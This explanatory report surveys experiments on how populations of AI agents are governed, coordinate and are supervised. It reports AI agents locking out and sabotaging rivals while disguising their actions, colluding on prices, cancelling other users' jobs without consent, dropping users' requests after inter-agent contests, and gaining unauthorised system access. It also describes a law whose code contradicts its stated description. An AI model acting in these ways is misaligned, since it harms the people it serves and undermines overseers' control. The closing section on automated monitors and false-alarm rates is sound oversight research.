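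Even the wording of the evolved rules reflects the score. The rule against attacks includes the justification that "minimizing conflict protects score". An agent that avoids violence for that reason may have no reason to avoid violence that isn't counted in the score. Because the rules are in plain English, a person can at least notice this and rewrite the sentence. Altera had a related problem with its Minecraft societies, where optimising one aspect could damage others.

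### Evolved rules against voted rules

*Internal vs. External* (Niranjani, Kumar and Tan, 2026) compared evolved rules with voted rules and with no rules. Each of its 180 runs used six agents and the same model as before. The evolved constitution was fixed in advance. In the voted condition, agents started with a blank constitution, and every ten turns each could propose up to two amendments, which were decided by simple majority. Half of the runs compared the three methods in three environments, with ten runs for each combination of method and environment.

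| Environment | No rules | Voted rules | Evolved rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Gridworld** (a longer version of the building game) | 0.257 | 0.319 | 0.458 |
| **Public goods game** | 0.336 | 0.376 | 0.472 |
| **Trading** | 0.429 | 0.419 | 0.438 |

Evolved rules clearly did best in both the gridworld and the public goods game. Voting beat having no rules in the public goods game, but in the gridworld the difference could be due to chance. No agent survived to the end of any gridworld run under any rules, which again shows how little the score has to do with survival.

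In the trading game, neither method made a detectable difference. Each agent had a private stock of goods and a private goal, and had to find others willing to trade. Whether a trade is good depends on what both sides hold and need, so a general rule adds little to an agent's own judgement. The search produced hedged advice, such as accepting fair trades and announcing what one needs. An operator whose agents mainly bargain in pairs may do better to work on something other than a constitution.

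### The public goods game and punishment

The public goods game is a social dilemma for several players. Each of the six agents receives 10 tokens per round and decides how many to put into a shared pool. The game multiplies the pool by a number m and splits it equally among the players. At m = 1.5:

- If all six contribute everything, the pool grows from 60 to 90 tokens and each gets 15.
- If one keeps its tokens while the other five contribute, the pool grows from 50 to 75. Each player's share is 12.5, so the free-rider ends up with 22.5 and the contributors with 12.5.
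- If the five contributors then each pay one token to punish the free-rider, and each token removes three, the free-rider is left with 22.5 − 15 = 7.5. The contributors have 11.5 each.

A contributed token returns m/6 to its owner and m to the whole group, so the game is a dilemma when m is between 1 and 6. At m = 1.5, an agent gains 7.5 tokens by withholding all ten, so it takes three punishers to make free-riding unprofitable.

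The evolved constitution has three rules for this game: contribute 10 tokens, spend one token punishing anyone who contributed less in the previous round, and announce each round that you will contribute fully. The punishment rule also forbids spending more than one token per round, so it deters a single free-rider but might not deter two. With two free-riders, the four contributors would have only four tokens to spend on punishment. If they split them evenly, each free-rider would keep 20 − 6 = 14 tokens, more than the 12.5 it could get by contributing.

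Niranjani and colleagues then changed the multiplier without changing the evolved rules.

| Multiplier | Each gets if all contribute | Each gets if all keep | No rules | Voted rules | Evolved rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **1.5** | 15 | 10 | 0.332 | 0.380 | 0.470 |
| **1.0** | 10 | 10 | 0.422 | 0.465 | 0.475 |
| **0.75** | 7.5 | 10 | 0.513 | 0.536 | 0.477 |

When the multiplier m is 0.75, a quarter of every contributed token is lost. The evolved rules still made agents contribute everything, and so went from performing best to performing worst. The agents could see the multiplier, so they evidently put a rule in their constitution ahead of their own interest and the group's. This obedience is useful to an operator while the rules are right, but if conditions change, the agents won't correct the operator's mistake.

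Scores can't be compared across rows of the table, because productivity is the agents' average wealth divided by what full contribution would have earned at that row's multiplier. Agents without rules scored higher at a multiplier of 0.75 than at 1.5, but they ended up poorer, with about 6.3 tokens per round instead of 7.1. The same definition explains why the evolved rules score about 0.475 in every row, so the steady score isn't evidence that they are robust. Players earn nothing after the Overseer removes them, and on average they last 30 of the 40 rounds, so full contribution always gives a productivity of 0.75 and a score of 0.375 + 0.100.

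### Why voters never proposed punishment

No agent proposed that agents pay to punish one another in any of the 30 runs with voting in the main comparison. Niranjani and colleagues conclude that a self-governing group is reluctant to make rules against its own members, and that this reluctance explains much of the advantage of evolved rules.

The rules that the agents passed suggest otherwise. In 29 of the 30 runs they adopted penalties, such as a cut in resources for anyone who contributed too little. Under one public goods constitution, the game would automatically deduct any shortfall. Nothing in the game carried out these penalties, though the agents seem to have assumed that something would. If a fine is automatic, no agent has to spend its own resources on enforcement. Peer punishment creates what *Corrupted by Reasoning* (2025) calls a second-order dilemma, since each agent would rather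 leave that spending to the others. Preferring automatic fines is sensible, and an operator could have made them work by adding the code to collect them.

The two methods also received different help. The instructions for the search explained that free-riding was best for an individual and full contribution best for the group, and they listed punishment among the available actions. A second prompt told an evaluating model to check whether the rules resisted free-riding and used punishment strategically. The voting prompts mentioned neither free-riding nor punishment, although the agents had read about punishment in the game's instructions. The researchers had also switched off the debate stage, so agents couldn't discuss proposals before voting. Only ten of the 30 runs were of the public goods game, and the trading game had no punishment action.

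It is also doubtful that punishment made the evolved rules succeed. Niranjani and colleagues report that agents spent no tokens on punishment in any public goods run. That seems about right for the evolved rules, since every agent had orders to contribute 10 tokens and there was hardly anyone to punish. The threat of punishment may have helped, but only a test of the same constitution without the punishment rule could show that.

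The conflict figure reported for the agents without rules is probably wrong. At m = 1.5, contributions can only add to the group's wealth, so even a group that contributed nothing would reach a productivity of 0.50. In the multiplier test, nine of the ten runs without rules fell below that. Only punishment destroys wealth, so the agents apparently punished one another without any rule about whom to punish or how much to spend. The scores of these nine runs are also slightly lower than the formula gives for zero conflict.

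Punishment without such a rule can do more harm than good. Studies cited in *The Politician, the Liar, and the Obedient Worker* found that punishment sustains cooperation among people, who even choose to move to groups that allow it. Teo (2026), in *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games*, compared agents with human players in groups of four, with 20 tokens per player per round. The option to punish raised people's final contributions by about 12 tokens. For agents running six sizes of the model Qwen 2.5, it lowered them by 0.25 to 2.32 tokens. At three of the six sizes, agents who contributed more received more punishment, while the largest model tended to punish those who contributed less. Qwen 2.5 is an old model family, and the program could not read some of the agents' answers and counted them as no punishment. Even so, an operator who allows punishment should state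 exactly who is to be punished.

### Laws that run as code

As the voters' unenforced fines illustrate, a rule in words takes effect only if the agents choose to follow it. In *Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?*, Rehm (2026) had agents write their laws as short computer programs instead. Five agents share a lake for 12 rounds, and each needs seven fish per round to survive. The fish they leave behind double before the next round, up to the lake's capacity. A law can limit catches, move savings between agents or remove a member from the group. The software first runs each proposed law on a copy of the world and rejects it if it breaks the game's basic constraints, for example by creating fish out of nothing. Voters then see a one-sentence summary and the immediate effects. If a majority approves, the law runs automatically every round.

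Rehm tested eight models, with five runs each. When the lake could support everyone, 52.5% of runs without laws lasted all 12 rounds without starvation, compared with 75% of runs with laws. The increase is promising, but it was no longer statistically significant after correcting for the number of comparisons. When the lake could sustain only four agents, the figures were 0% without laws and 2.5% with them.

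The agents knew that removing members would reduce the demand for fish. Of 2,171 proposed laws, 17% would have removed a member whom the ballot named, but voters passed only 1.6% of those. To find out why, Rehm showed voters different versions of a law from one run. When the removal was immediate and the ballot named the victim, 8% voted for it. When the removal was delayed to a later round, so that the list of immediate effects named nobody, 55% did. Ignorance doesn't explain the gap, because the voter's stated reason mentioned the removal in two-thirds of the votes on the delayed version, and the gap remained when voters saw the full code.

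Removing a member to save fish is much harsher than fining a free-rider, so these votes don't directly explain the missing punishment rule. But both experiments fit the idea that agents accept impersonal, automatic penalties and avoid those that require them to act against a particular agent now. The experiments also show how much power ballot designers have. Before a vote, an operator could test each law on the present state and several possible futures, and list whom it would affect in each. When Rehm's ballots named the future victim of the delayed removal, approval fell from 55% to 33%, so disclosure reduces the effect but doesn't eliminate it.

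People should also compare a law's description with its code. In the baseline runs, only one law removed several named members. It was described as a fair lottery, but its code had no lottery and sorted agents by how long they had been in the game.

Sometimes a group needs something other than better rules. When Rehm gave the group on the overfished lake a starting reserve of 100 units, survival without starvation rose from 2.5% to 27.5%. In ten of the 11 successful runs all five agents stayed, because they passed laws to share the reserve and rarely considered removing anyone. Letting the models reason at length before proposing and voting raised survival by the same amount, but in all 11 of those successes the group removed members. An operator who looked only at the survival rate would miss this difference.

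### Choosing a method

People should write the rules that protect those outside the agent population, because in all these experiments the score or vote concerned only the agents. At the clinic, neither a search for the rules that best fill the calendar nor a vote among the booking agents would give much weight to patients who phone. The operator should write a rule to protect these patients, make it as specific as "deposit first", and have software enforce it where possible.

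Evolution suits repetitive work with a measurable result, if the simulation resembles the real conditions and those conditions are stable. The clinic could use it to work out when agents should release a slot and in what order to offer swaps. Before relying on the result, the operator should test it with the incentives changed, as Niranjani and colleagues did. The search could also include several conditions from the start. In the public goods game, adding a clause that told agents to contribute only if the multiplier is above 1 would have prevented the failure. Nothing in a search run only at a multiplier of 1.5 would favor that clause.

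Voting is more useful when conditions change in ways that the agents notice before the operator does. At all three multipliers, voted rules scored higher than no rules, although the difference at 0.75 was small. The agents need a way to enforce the rules they pass, and someone has to watch for a few members steering the vote. The voting in Emergence World showed that near-unanimous approval doesn't prove a rule is good.

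Niranjani and colleagues suggest evolving a constitution first and then letting the agents amend it by vote. Nobody has tested this. At a multiplier of 0.75, voters might quickly repeal the order to contribute everything, but with a vote only every ten rounds, they would already have lost a quarter of their tokens in each of the first ten. They might also repeal rules they dislike but the group needs. A sensible first trial would let agents amend the working procedures but not the limits that protect people, and would change the multiplier halfway through a run. The operator could then measure how many rounds the agents take to replace a rule that has stopped working, and whether they keep the rules that still work.

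## Dividing work and settling conflicts between agents

A constitution describes how agents should behave, but it usually doesn't specify who does which job or who gives way when two agents compete for the same thing. An operator can have agents work independently and combine the results, give them a forum where they divide the work themselves, assign fixed roles, or put one agent in charge. If the job doesn't need several agents, the operator can use just one.

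*Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) compared single agents with four team designs in 260 configurations, all with the same tools, prompts and computing budget. Teams gained the most in financial analysis, where a team with a coordinator did 80.8% better than a single agent. They lost the most in planning in a game, where independent agents did 70% worse than a single agent and every other team design did at least 39% worse. Agents can work on parts of a financial question separately, but each step in a plan depends on the one before, and agents that each have only some of the information must condense it into messages.

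The coordinator also helped contain mistakes. Independent teams amplified errors 17.2-fold, compared with 4.4-fold when a coordinator checked the work before combining it. Kim and colleagues used these results to build a formula that picked the best design for 87% of held-out configurations. The formula explains only about 37% of the variation in performance, so it is better at ranking designs than at predicting how well one will do.

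They also found that extra agents tend to hurt performance once a single agent gets more than 45% of a task right. Vals AI's *Do Agent Teams Pay Off?* (2026) reports an exception on a test of building 50 web applications, where OpenAI's GPT 6 Sol scored 77.6% alone and 84.9% when leading up to five helpers. But the team cost 2.5 times as much as the single agent, whereas Kim and colleagues kept budgets equal. The single agent scored 89% when allowed to reason for longer, at $4.82 per application compared with $3.07 for the team.

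None of the other three comparisons by Vals AI showed a statistically significant gain. In the most expensive comparison, a team running Claude Opus 5.5 cost $122 per application and took almost three hours, while the single agent cost $24 and took 75 minutes. The team scored 3.4 points higher, but each setup ran only once, so the difference could be chance. Most of the extra money went on re-reading, because each helper resends its copy of the specification and its notes to the model at every call.

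Results with older models are similarly mixed. *Do More Agents Help?* (Lin, 2026) found that five of six team designs using GPT-4.1 scored between 2.6 and 11.3 points below a matched single agent. But Anthropic reported that a lead agent with helpers beat a single agent by 90.2% on an internal research test, where a question breaks up into many independent searches. An operator should probably try a single agent with more reasoning time first, and add agents when the work divides into independent parts.

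### A shared forum for finding software flaws

Searching for security flaws is about as easy to split into separate parts as any work can be. In experiments published in August 2026, Anthropic gave 45 agents the same instruction to find flaws in 15 open-source projects. Each agent had its own virtual machine (a simulated computer), and all shared a forum where they reviewed one another's findings. A separate agent decided whether each reported flaw was real and new. For comparison, other agents worked alone, each on a part of the code the researchers had chosen.

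With the model Mythos Preview, the group using the forum found 266 flaws and the independent agents found 21. But the group also used about four times as many tokens (units of text that a model processes), 27 million against 6.5 million. The independent agents had been told to search the core code, while roughly half of the flaws the group found were outside it. Within the core code, Anthropic judges that both used about the same number of tokens per flaw.

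Much of the difference therefore seems to come from letting agents choose where to search. A fairer test of the forum would have given the independent agents that freedom too. Agents on the forum also built tools for themselves and began to specialise in particular kinds of flaw, which are benefits that the total doesn't capture. The two methods found only 12 flaws in common, so the group of 45 missed nine of the 21 that the independent agents found. An operator who has the resources to run both methods should do so.

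The choice of model mattered a great deal. With Opus 4.8 in the same arrangement, the group found 41 flaws.

### Roles and leaders in larger teams

Building a program together is harder for agents than searching for flaws. If one agent misses a flaw, the others can carry on, but one agent's change to a program can break another's. Anthropic gave groups of 10 to 80 agents 12 hours to build a text-based fantasy game for web browsers. Some groups were told only to form teams. Others were also told which teams to form, such as programming, artistic direction and play-testing. A third set had a chief executive whose assignments everyone had to accept.

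The three prompts made little difference. All the games were bad, with confusing interfaces and a pace no human player could follow. This is only weak evidence against roles and leaders in general, because the agents had poor judgement about what makes a game enjoyable, and making one of them chief executive does not improve its judgement.

How well agents combined their work did vary. Programmers submit a change to shared code as a pull request, which somebody then merges or rejects. In groups of 80, agents running Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 opened 876 and 980 pull requests, but few were merged. The changes often conflicted, and the agents then abandoned them. Agents running Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview merged most of theirs, but mainly because each agent kept to its own files.

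Anthropic detected this by measuring code sharing. For each file an agent worked on, the measure takes the share that other agents wrote, then averages across files, weighting each file by the agent's own share. An agent that wrote 90% of one file and 10% of another would score 0.9 × 0.1 + 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.18. Only Sonnet 5 combined a high merge rate with relatively high sharing. An operator who tracked only merge rates would have mistaken agents avoiding one another for agents cooperating.

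Having a leader worked for a much larger group when the task was more suitable. The 1,000 agents that reproduced the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem were one leader and 999 helpers, according to Martin. They had 60 statements to prove. The leader split up the work, and the agents used a shared database to claim tasks, leave notes and record finished work. The job took 28.7 hours and used a third as many output tokens as an earlier version, in which dozens of agents relied on a specialised platform and a researcher's guidance.

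Unlike the game, this project came with a list of milestones, and a computer could check every proof, so success didn't depend on anyone's taste. The agents also started with 47 results proved earlier. Martin describes no run without the leader or without the database, so it is unclear how much either contributed. The database probably helped, since agents in the earlier project failed at first because they lost track of the project's state. When 100 agents shared one machine, more than half of the runs had to stop or restart because they ran out of memory, disk space or processing power.

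A leader can also lose ethical constraints when dividing up work. In the simulated firms of Shen and colleagues, this happened when a manager split up a task without passing the constraints on. Whoever divides the work should include the constraints in every part.

### When every agent makes the same choice

Agents with the same model and similar prompts tend to have the same ideas. In one project, 18 of 30 agents gave their branches the same name. Those 18 had all come online at once, so none could see that the name was already taken. In a writing workshop with no set subject, several agents in several runs called their first story "The Cartographer's Last Commission". When Anthropic asked another group to build something impressive, more than half chose a ray tracer (a program that draws realistic light) or a compiler. These agents could talk to one another, but those with similar projects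 still ran into the same failures.

The same habit becomes harmful when a resource is limited. The agents that flooded a job queue had each written a small program that requested a place 30 times a second. In the worst run reported, the queue accepted only about one request in 20,000. Retrying quickly makes sense for an agent that expects the others to wait, and every agent evidently reasoned that way.

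Anthropic suggests a central forum where agents can agree on protocols, but warns that its success depends on the agents' prompts and on how readily the model collaborates. A more dependable fix is to have the queue accept one request per agent and make each agent wait a random time before retrying. Starting agents a few minutes apart would also let later ones see what earlier ones have chosen. Anthropic tested none of these ideas, but the queue changes are standard practice in ordinary software.

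Similar agents can also settle on the same price. In the pricing game described at the beginning, the agents kept prices up even without a private channel. Economists would expect sellers with identical goods and costs to undercut one another until the price is close to the wholesale cost, because a seller that charges a penny more loses its customers. But each agent could see the others' prices on the public board, so a cut would have brought an immediate response and gained the seller nothing.

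Monitoring or banning messages won't stop the sellers from colluding. An operator could compare prices with costs, which reveals collusion however the sellers arrange it. It could also publish prices late or only as averages. A delay would let a seller that cuts its price keep its new customers for a while, but it would also make it harder for customers to compare offers. Running the sellers on different models might help too. These remedies have not been tested in Anthropic's game.

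### When the group ignores a decisive fact

Too much agreement can also ruin a decision when one member knows better. Anthropic's test with groups of four, mentioned earlier, used what psychologists call a hidden profile. The agents choose between two options, such as job candidates. The facts all four know favour the worse candidate, while facts known only to individual agents show the other is better. The group discusses the choice and then votes.

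A single agent with all the facts almost always chose correctly, but groups running any model except Mythos 5 did so in at most 36% of runs, below the 50% expected from guessing. Discussion can fail because an agent doesn't mention what only it knows, or because it does but gives in once the others agree. The second failure resembles the conformity that can trap a whole population, except that here the agents have evidence that should change their minds.

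Telling agents to believe every lone dissenter would help them on the hidden profile but hurt them when the dissenter is lying. In a companion experiment, an agent made 10 to 15 decisions, such as which route to take, relying on reports from four scripted scouts. One scout lied at a fixed rate, and the agent had no warning that any source might be unreliable. Because the scouts' reports overlapped, the lies eventually contradicted the honest reports. At higher rates of lying, accuracy stayed near 85% with Mythos 5 but fell to 62% with the Sonnet models.

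If the facts fit into one agent's context, the simplest solution is to give them all to that agent and let it decide. If they don't fit, each agent could write its facts into a shared record before any agent states a preference. That should prevent the first failure, but it has not been tested in this setting, and the group could still give the decisive fact too little weight.

### Incompatible instructions

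The agents choosing a candidate shared a goal, but the three agents in the rewriting conflict mentioned earlier had orders that could not all be carried out. Anthropic ran this scenario 120 times for each model, giving the agents four hours on a shared machine each time.

Every model quickly assumed that the others were obstructing it on purpose. Agents locked one another out of accounts, shut down one another's programs and disguised what they were doing. In many runs one agent won by force, and in others all but one gave up. The usual outcome with Mythos 5 was a truce, which Anthropic counted only when all three agents agreed to a resolution.

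The agents that made peace had worked out that their rivals were also following instructions. Many apologised in notes left with the code, removed their sabotage and asked for a person to step in. That is close to the ideal response, although it came after the damage. Some Mythos 5 agents held performance contests, which is more troubling because the losing agents conceded gracefully and dropped what their own users had asked for, even though no user had agreed to let a contest decide. A truce between agents can therefore end a conflict in a way that people would not accept.

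An operator can prevent most of this before the agents start. A register of who is responsible for each shared system would have exposed the clash immediately. Agents also shouldn't have permission to remove one another's access, and they need a quick way to reach a person who can choose between conflicting orders. Anthropic didn't test these precautions, so their effect is unknown, although withholding that permission would stop agents from locking each other out.

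### When everyone brings their own agent

Sometimes nobody can assign the work, because each agent belongs to a different person. In *Worse Together*, Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen (2026) compared teams of such agents with a single coordinator that served everyone. They used 77 scenarios in four environments and up to five models, usually with 20 runs per scenario and arrangement. People's requests competed for a limited resource but left room for compromise. The agents could message one another in only some of the runs. Teams did worse than the coordinator in all four environments, for reasons that varied by environment.

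The first environment was a shared computing budget. Between 4 and 16 researchers each gave an agent a list of jobs to run overnight. In one scenario, four people's jobs needed 288 million tokens from a budget of 100 million, so the agents had to decide whose work mattered most. With Opus 5, the coordinator achieved 64% of the best possible value, compared with 30% for a team whose agents could message each other and 7% for a team whose agents couldn't. As teams grew from 4 to 16 agents, the share of Sonnet 5 agents that did anything fell from 66% to 10%.

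Agents running GPT and Qwen models had the opposite fault. They cancelled or cut back other people's jobs without consent 3.9 to 7.1 times per run, which Opus 5 agents never did. Runs with such interference usually scored higher, so an operator who looked only at the score would favour agents that interfere.

Adding a leader with no jobs of its own helped at every team size, because the team had lacked an agent responsible for setting priorities. When the leader was told to rank jobs by value, the team beat the coordinator in groups of four and eight, but not 16. It didn't seem to matter much whether the leader had sole control or could only advise.

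In the second environment, four programmers wanted their fixes merged before a deadline that not all could meet. The Opus 5 team achieved 81% of the value of the best plan, and the coordinator 92%. A leader that announced the order of priority and dropped the last fix raised the team to 97%. Without a leader, Opus 5 agents that knew the order did about as well, and so did Sonnet 5 agents that were also told to drop the last fix. These tests had only five runs per scenario.

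#### The clinic experiment

The third environment was a fully booked clinic, where 17 to 52 agents each represented a caller. To fit in an urgent patient, an agent had to move a routine appointment, then notify and rebook the displaced patient. A run counted as a success for the urgent patient only if both patients got appointments. The facts that made a case urgent arrived in a single call in half of the scenarios and were spread over two to five calls in the rest.

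When the facts were scattered, teams running GPT-5.6-sol succeeded 56.9% of the time, compared with 92.6% for the coordinator. The gap was only four points when all the facts were in one call, so this model's difficulty was putting information together. The Opus 5 team, by contrast, lagged by more than 12 points in both conditions, and in 80% of the scattered cases it missed, some agent had every relevant fact by the end. The agents often booked the patient for a later day to avoid moving somebody's routine appointment.

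Messaging helped surprisingly little. Opus 5 teams succeeded 81.0% of the time without it and 69.5% with it, counting only runs completed under both conditions. The clinic had shared patient notes and a calendar, which let agents coordinate without messages. The computing budget had no such notes, and the performance of teams without messaging collapsed. A good shared record may be more useful than a chat channel, at least for work that revolves around records.

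Paliskara and colleagues then gave the team three specific instructions:

- Don't pass an urgent patient on to anything other than a visit the same day.
- Act on information about a patient even if it comes from another caller, and look up that patient's record.
- Make the booking before ending the call.

Success rose from 70.5% to 95.3% for Opus 5 and from 65.3% to 91.8% for Sonnet 5, which shows that much of a team's shortfall can come from vague procedures, as with the "deposit first" rule in the building game. Both results were also higher than the coordinators' 84.3% and 74.2%. But the coordinators apparently had no such instructions, so this doesn't show that a well-instructed team is better than a well-instructed coordinator.

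#### Ordering before reading the messages

In the fourth environment, agents arranged a group meal, a restaurant booking or a trip for 4, 8 or 16 people. One person made a special request, such as ordering only a side dish or eating early because of medication. The coordinator honored the request about twice as often as teams did. Agents had sent the request to the agent placing the order in at least 94% of completed runs, but it had reached that agent's context in only 47–67% of them. In the rest, the agent placed the order before reading its messages.

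Adding a leader did not help. When Paliskara and colleagues reran failed Opus 5 cases unchanged, 45.5% succeeded, which shows how much chance was involved. When only a leader could place the order, 47.4% succeeded. A leader can also order too early. With a runtime gate that blocked the order until the agent had read every waiting message, 73.1% succeeded. Written rules against ordering early and overriding others helped somewhat, but teams still did much worse than the coordinator.

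The gate doesn't solve everything. Agents made at least one edit that went against the person's request in 65–77% of team runs, depending on the model. In more than half of the Claude teams' runs, agents also made an unfounded claim about somebody. Claude Opus 5, one of the two models these teams ran on, identified those claims, and the researchers did not check its judgements against people's. They found no proof that either behaviour caused the poor results.

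A single coordinator would avoid many of these problems, but people may not want to tell one agent everything. Strangers whose agents meet on a booking site also have no common employer to appoint a coordinator. A platform can still add shared notes, a clear order of priority and a gate without choosing anyone's agent.

### Sharing scarce resources

In all these environments there was too little to satisfy every agent, but an agent that lost out could carry on. The stakes were higher in GovSim, an early simulation that Piatti, Jin and colleagues introduced in *Cooperate or Collapse* in 2024 to test whether agents could share a resource without exhausting it. Rehm's overfished lake, where agents could vote to remove one another, poses the same kind of problem. Paliskara and colleagues point out that GovSim measures a game payoff, which is limited evidence of how well an agent serves a person.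 In *Multi-Agent AI Systems Need Institutional Design, Not Just Model-Level Alignment*, Guzman Piedrahita, Jin and colleagues argue that agents sharing finite resources need institutions to govern them even if each agent is well aligned.

Hansen, Tonini and colleagues (2026), in *The Energy Society*, made thinking itself the scarce resource. Five agents, each running a different small model, lived through up to 30 days. Every token they produced used up energy, and an agent that ran out stopped working until another gave it some. The cost of a call was

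C = 0.015 × T × √S

where T is the number of tokens and S the size of the model in billions of parameters. A thousand tokens cost 30 units for a model of size 4 and 45 for one of size 9. Agents earned energy by answering exam questions worth 200, 500 or 800 units, with 12 to choose from each day. If several answered the same question correctly, they split the reward. Each morning the agents recommended actions to one another, then each chose for itself.

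In half of the runs, agents were told to maximise their own energy. The three smallest models lasted all 30 days, the two larger ones lasted 14.0 and 5.2 days on average, and no agent donated anything. In the other runs, agents were told to maximise the group's total energy. The larger models then lasted longer, for 19.2 and 10.4 days, because the small ones kept reviving them. One small model spent 29% of its actions on donations and ran out of energy in two of the five runs.

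This generosity looks like a poor way to serve the group. The two larger models earned less than half the energy they spent, so each revival kept a loss-making agent running. None of the five earned more than it spent, but these figures seem to count donations as spending by the giver and not as income for the receiver, which makes the group look worse off than it was. Telling agents to care about the group is not enough if they can't tell which help is worth giving. An operator could show each agent what the others earn and spend, or limit how much one may give away.

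#### Talking, scarcity and sabotage

Hansen and colleagues also removed the morning discussion. Collisions, in which agents picked the same question, rose from 12.8 to 21.0 per run with selfish goals and from 8.6 to 21.4 with shared ones. The researchers credit discussion with preventing collisions. But agents saved energy by not talking, so more of them stayed active, and more active agents collide more often. When the researchers kept the discussion but dropped the extra charge for larger models, all five agents survived and there were still 19 to 20 collisions per run. Discussion therefore probably helps less than the first comparison suggests.

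Halving the number of questions did not cause a collapse, and the three small models still lasted all 30 days with selfish goals. These results are only somewhat encouraging, because six questions were still enough for each of the five agents to have one, whereas Rehm's lake didn't have enough food for everyone.

Agents could also sabotage a question for ten units, so that nobody earned anything from it. Only one model did this, four times across all its runs, but sabotage also used up the agent's turn and its chance to earn. In Anthropic's rewriting conflict, stopping a rival brought an agent closer to its goal, and sabotage was common. The two results would be consistent if agents attack when it helps them reach their goals. In the morning discussions, agents with selfish goals more often used a subtler tactic, steering several others towards the same question while avoiding it themselves.

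The experiments used five small models and five runs per condition, so these findings are closer to hypotheses than results. The scarcity and sabotage tests are worth repeating with fewer questions than agents and with stronger models.

### Do more capable models solve this?

Newer models have improved at several of these tasks. They merge more of their work, are harder to fool with false reports, and usually end a conflict with a truce. Groups of Mythos 5 agents also pay far more attention to facts that only one member knows. If this trend continued, an operator could wait for the next model to do these tasks better.

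The improvement is uneven, though. Sonnet 5 shared code best, and it came out after Mythos Preview but belongs to a less powerful line. Something in its training may have mattered more than raw ability. Mythos-class agents could also lock out rivals faster. Anthropic concludes that coordination doesn't naturally follow from intelligence or from aligning agents one at a time.

In the computing budget test in *Worse Together*, the Opus 5 team did about as well as the Sonnet 5 coordinator, at 30% and 32%, so the stronger model only made up for the worse arrangement. At the clinic, GPT-5.6-sol was the best of the five coordinators when the facts were scattered, yet its team came third. A model's performance when it has all the information is a poor guide to how its copies will perform when each has only part of it. Agents overrode people's requests about equally often whichever of the four models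 they ran on.

*AgentWorld* (Shu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested teams of 3 to 20 agents with different abilities, which worked together in an online game for at least 50 rounds. The best of four models completed 52% of the tasks. None of the four, which included Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-5 Mini, was among the strongest available, so this score is not a limit on what a newer team can do. The failures, such as confused roles and plans that broke down over time, are still useful things to look for in a newer team.

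The evidence favours combining a better model with a better arrangement of the agents. It also suggests diagnosing the failure before choosing a remedy, since having a leader fixed the shared budget but did not help with the group meal.

| Symptom | Remedy | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| **A team costs much more than it gains** | Use a single agent with more reasoning time | GPT 6 Sol rose from 77.6% to 89% alone, compared with 84.9% for the cheaper team (Vals AI) |
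| **Agents lose track of a large project** | Shared database of tasks, with a leader to divide them | 1,000 agents completed a proof, with no comparison run (Martin) |
| **Agents flood a queue or duplicate one another** | Limit requests, randomise waiting times, stagger starts | Untested in Anthropic's experiments |
| **Few agents act, or trivial jobs use up a shared budget** | A leader that ranks jobs by value | Beat leaderless teams at every size, and the coordinator with four or eight users (Paliskara and colleagues) |
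| **Agents finish work in the wrong order** | Tell everyone the priorities and what to drop | Opus 5 rose from 81% to 97% with a leader and about as high without one, in few runs (Paliskara and colleagues) |
| **Agents put off urgent cases** | Specific instructions for each step | Opus 5 rose from 70.5% to 95.3% (Paliskara and colleagues) |
| **An agent acts before reading its messages** | A runtime gate | Rescued 73.1% of failed Opus 5 runs, compared with 45.5% for a plain rerun (Paliskara and colleagues) |
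| **The group ignores a decisive fact** | Give one agent all the facts | Almost always right, while most models' groups managed 17–36% (Anthropic) |
| **Sellers match prices** | Compare prices with costs, delay or average published prices | Removing private messages failed, the rest is untested (Anthropic) |
| **Agents sabotage one another over conflicting orders** | One owner per system, fewer permissions, a person to appeal to | Untested, though 98% of Mythos 5 runs ended in a truce (Anthropic) |
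| **Agents exhaust themselves helping costly ones** | Show earnings and spending, cap donations | Untested (Hansen and colleagues) |

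## Supervising thousands of agents: automatic limits, reviewing agents and people

Operators can't fix problems they don't notice, and a large population of agents does far more than people can watch. Suppose 1,000 agents each take one action a minute for 30 hours, for a total of 1.8 million actions. At 30 seconds per action, reviewing them all would take 15,000 hours. Keeping pace with the agents would require 500 people reading without a break, one for every two agents.

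Much smaller populations also produce too much for people to read. In *Agents in Games* (2026), an experiment by the start-up investor Y Combinator, 50 agents playing Minecraft sent about 5,900 messages in three hours. Reading them at the same speed would take about 49 hours, not counting any time spent reviewing the agents' actions. An operator could slow the agents down until people can keep up, but Akkil and colleagues point out that the population would then work at human speed and lose the autonomy that made it useful.

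### Why most alarms are false

Software can read everything, but its mistakes cause more trouble when real problems are rare. In the same illustration, suppose one action in 10,000 is bad, and an automatic reviewer catches 90% of the bad actions and wrongly flags 1% of the good ones. It would catch 162 of the 180 bad actions but also flag about 18,000 good ones, so fewer than one alarm in 100 would be real. A person who spent five minutes on each alarm would need about 1,500 hours.

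If p is the share of actions that are bad, s the share of bad actions the reviewer catches and f the share of good actions it wrongly flags, then the share of alarms that are genuine is

ps / (ps + (1 − p)f)

A perfect detection rate would add only 18 genuine alarms. Reducing f helps much more, but the reviewer could flag only about one good action in 11,000 for half of the alarms to be genuine. It is usually easier to add another reviewer and pass on only the actions that both flag. The table shows the results if the second reviewer has the same error rates.

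| | Bad actions passed on | Good actions passed on | Genuine share | Human time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **One reviewer** | 162 | 17,998 | 0.9% | 1,513 hours |
| **Two reviewers with unrelated errors** | 146 | 180 | 45% | 27 hours |
| **Two reviewers with identical errors** | 162 | 17,998 | 0.9% | 1,513 hours |

If the two reviewers' errors are unrelated, one person could almost handle the alarms during the run, but 34 bad actions would go undetected instead of 18. A second reviewer that makes the same mistakes as the first provides no benefit.

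After Claude models gained unauthorised access to real computer systems during cybersecurity exercises, Anthropic ran an even larger search, covering roughly 481 million transcripts of what models read, wrote and did. A simple scan flagged 9.2 million of them for signs of internet access, such as web addresses. Claude then reviewed these and found the four known incidents again, but no others of similar severity. People spending 30 seconds on each flagged transcript would have needed about 77,000 hours.

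A narrower search of about 141,000 transcripts had missed one of the four incidents because it did not include the relevant transcripts. Staff came across them while collecting material for METR, an outside evaluator. An operator should make sure a reviewer receives every log before adjusting the reviewer's error rates.

### Training, and what the theory says about it

Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* (2026) divides the risk from agents into how likely a failure is and how much damage it could do. Training mainly reduces the likelihood. It can help even in situations for which nobody wrote a rule, and it benefits every agent running the model. But people give better agents more access. Anthropic now routinely gives its agents enough access to take down an internal service, which it would have refused to do a year earlier.

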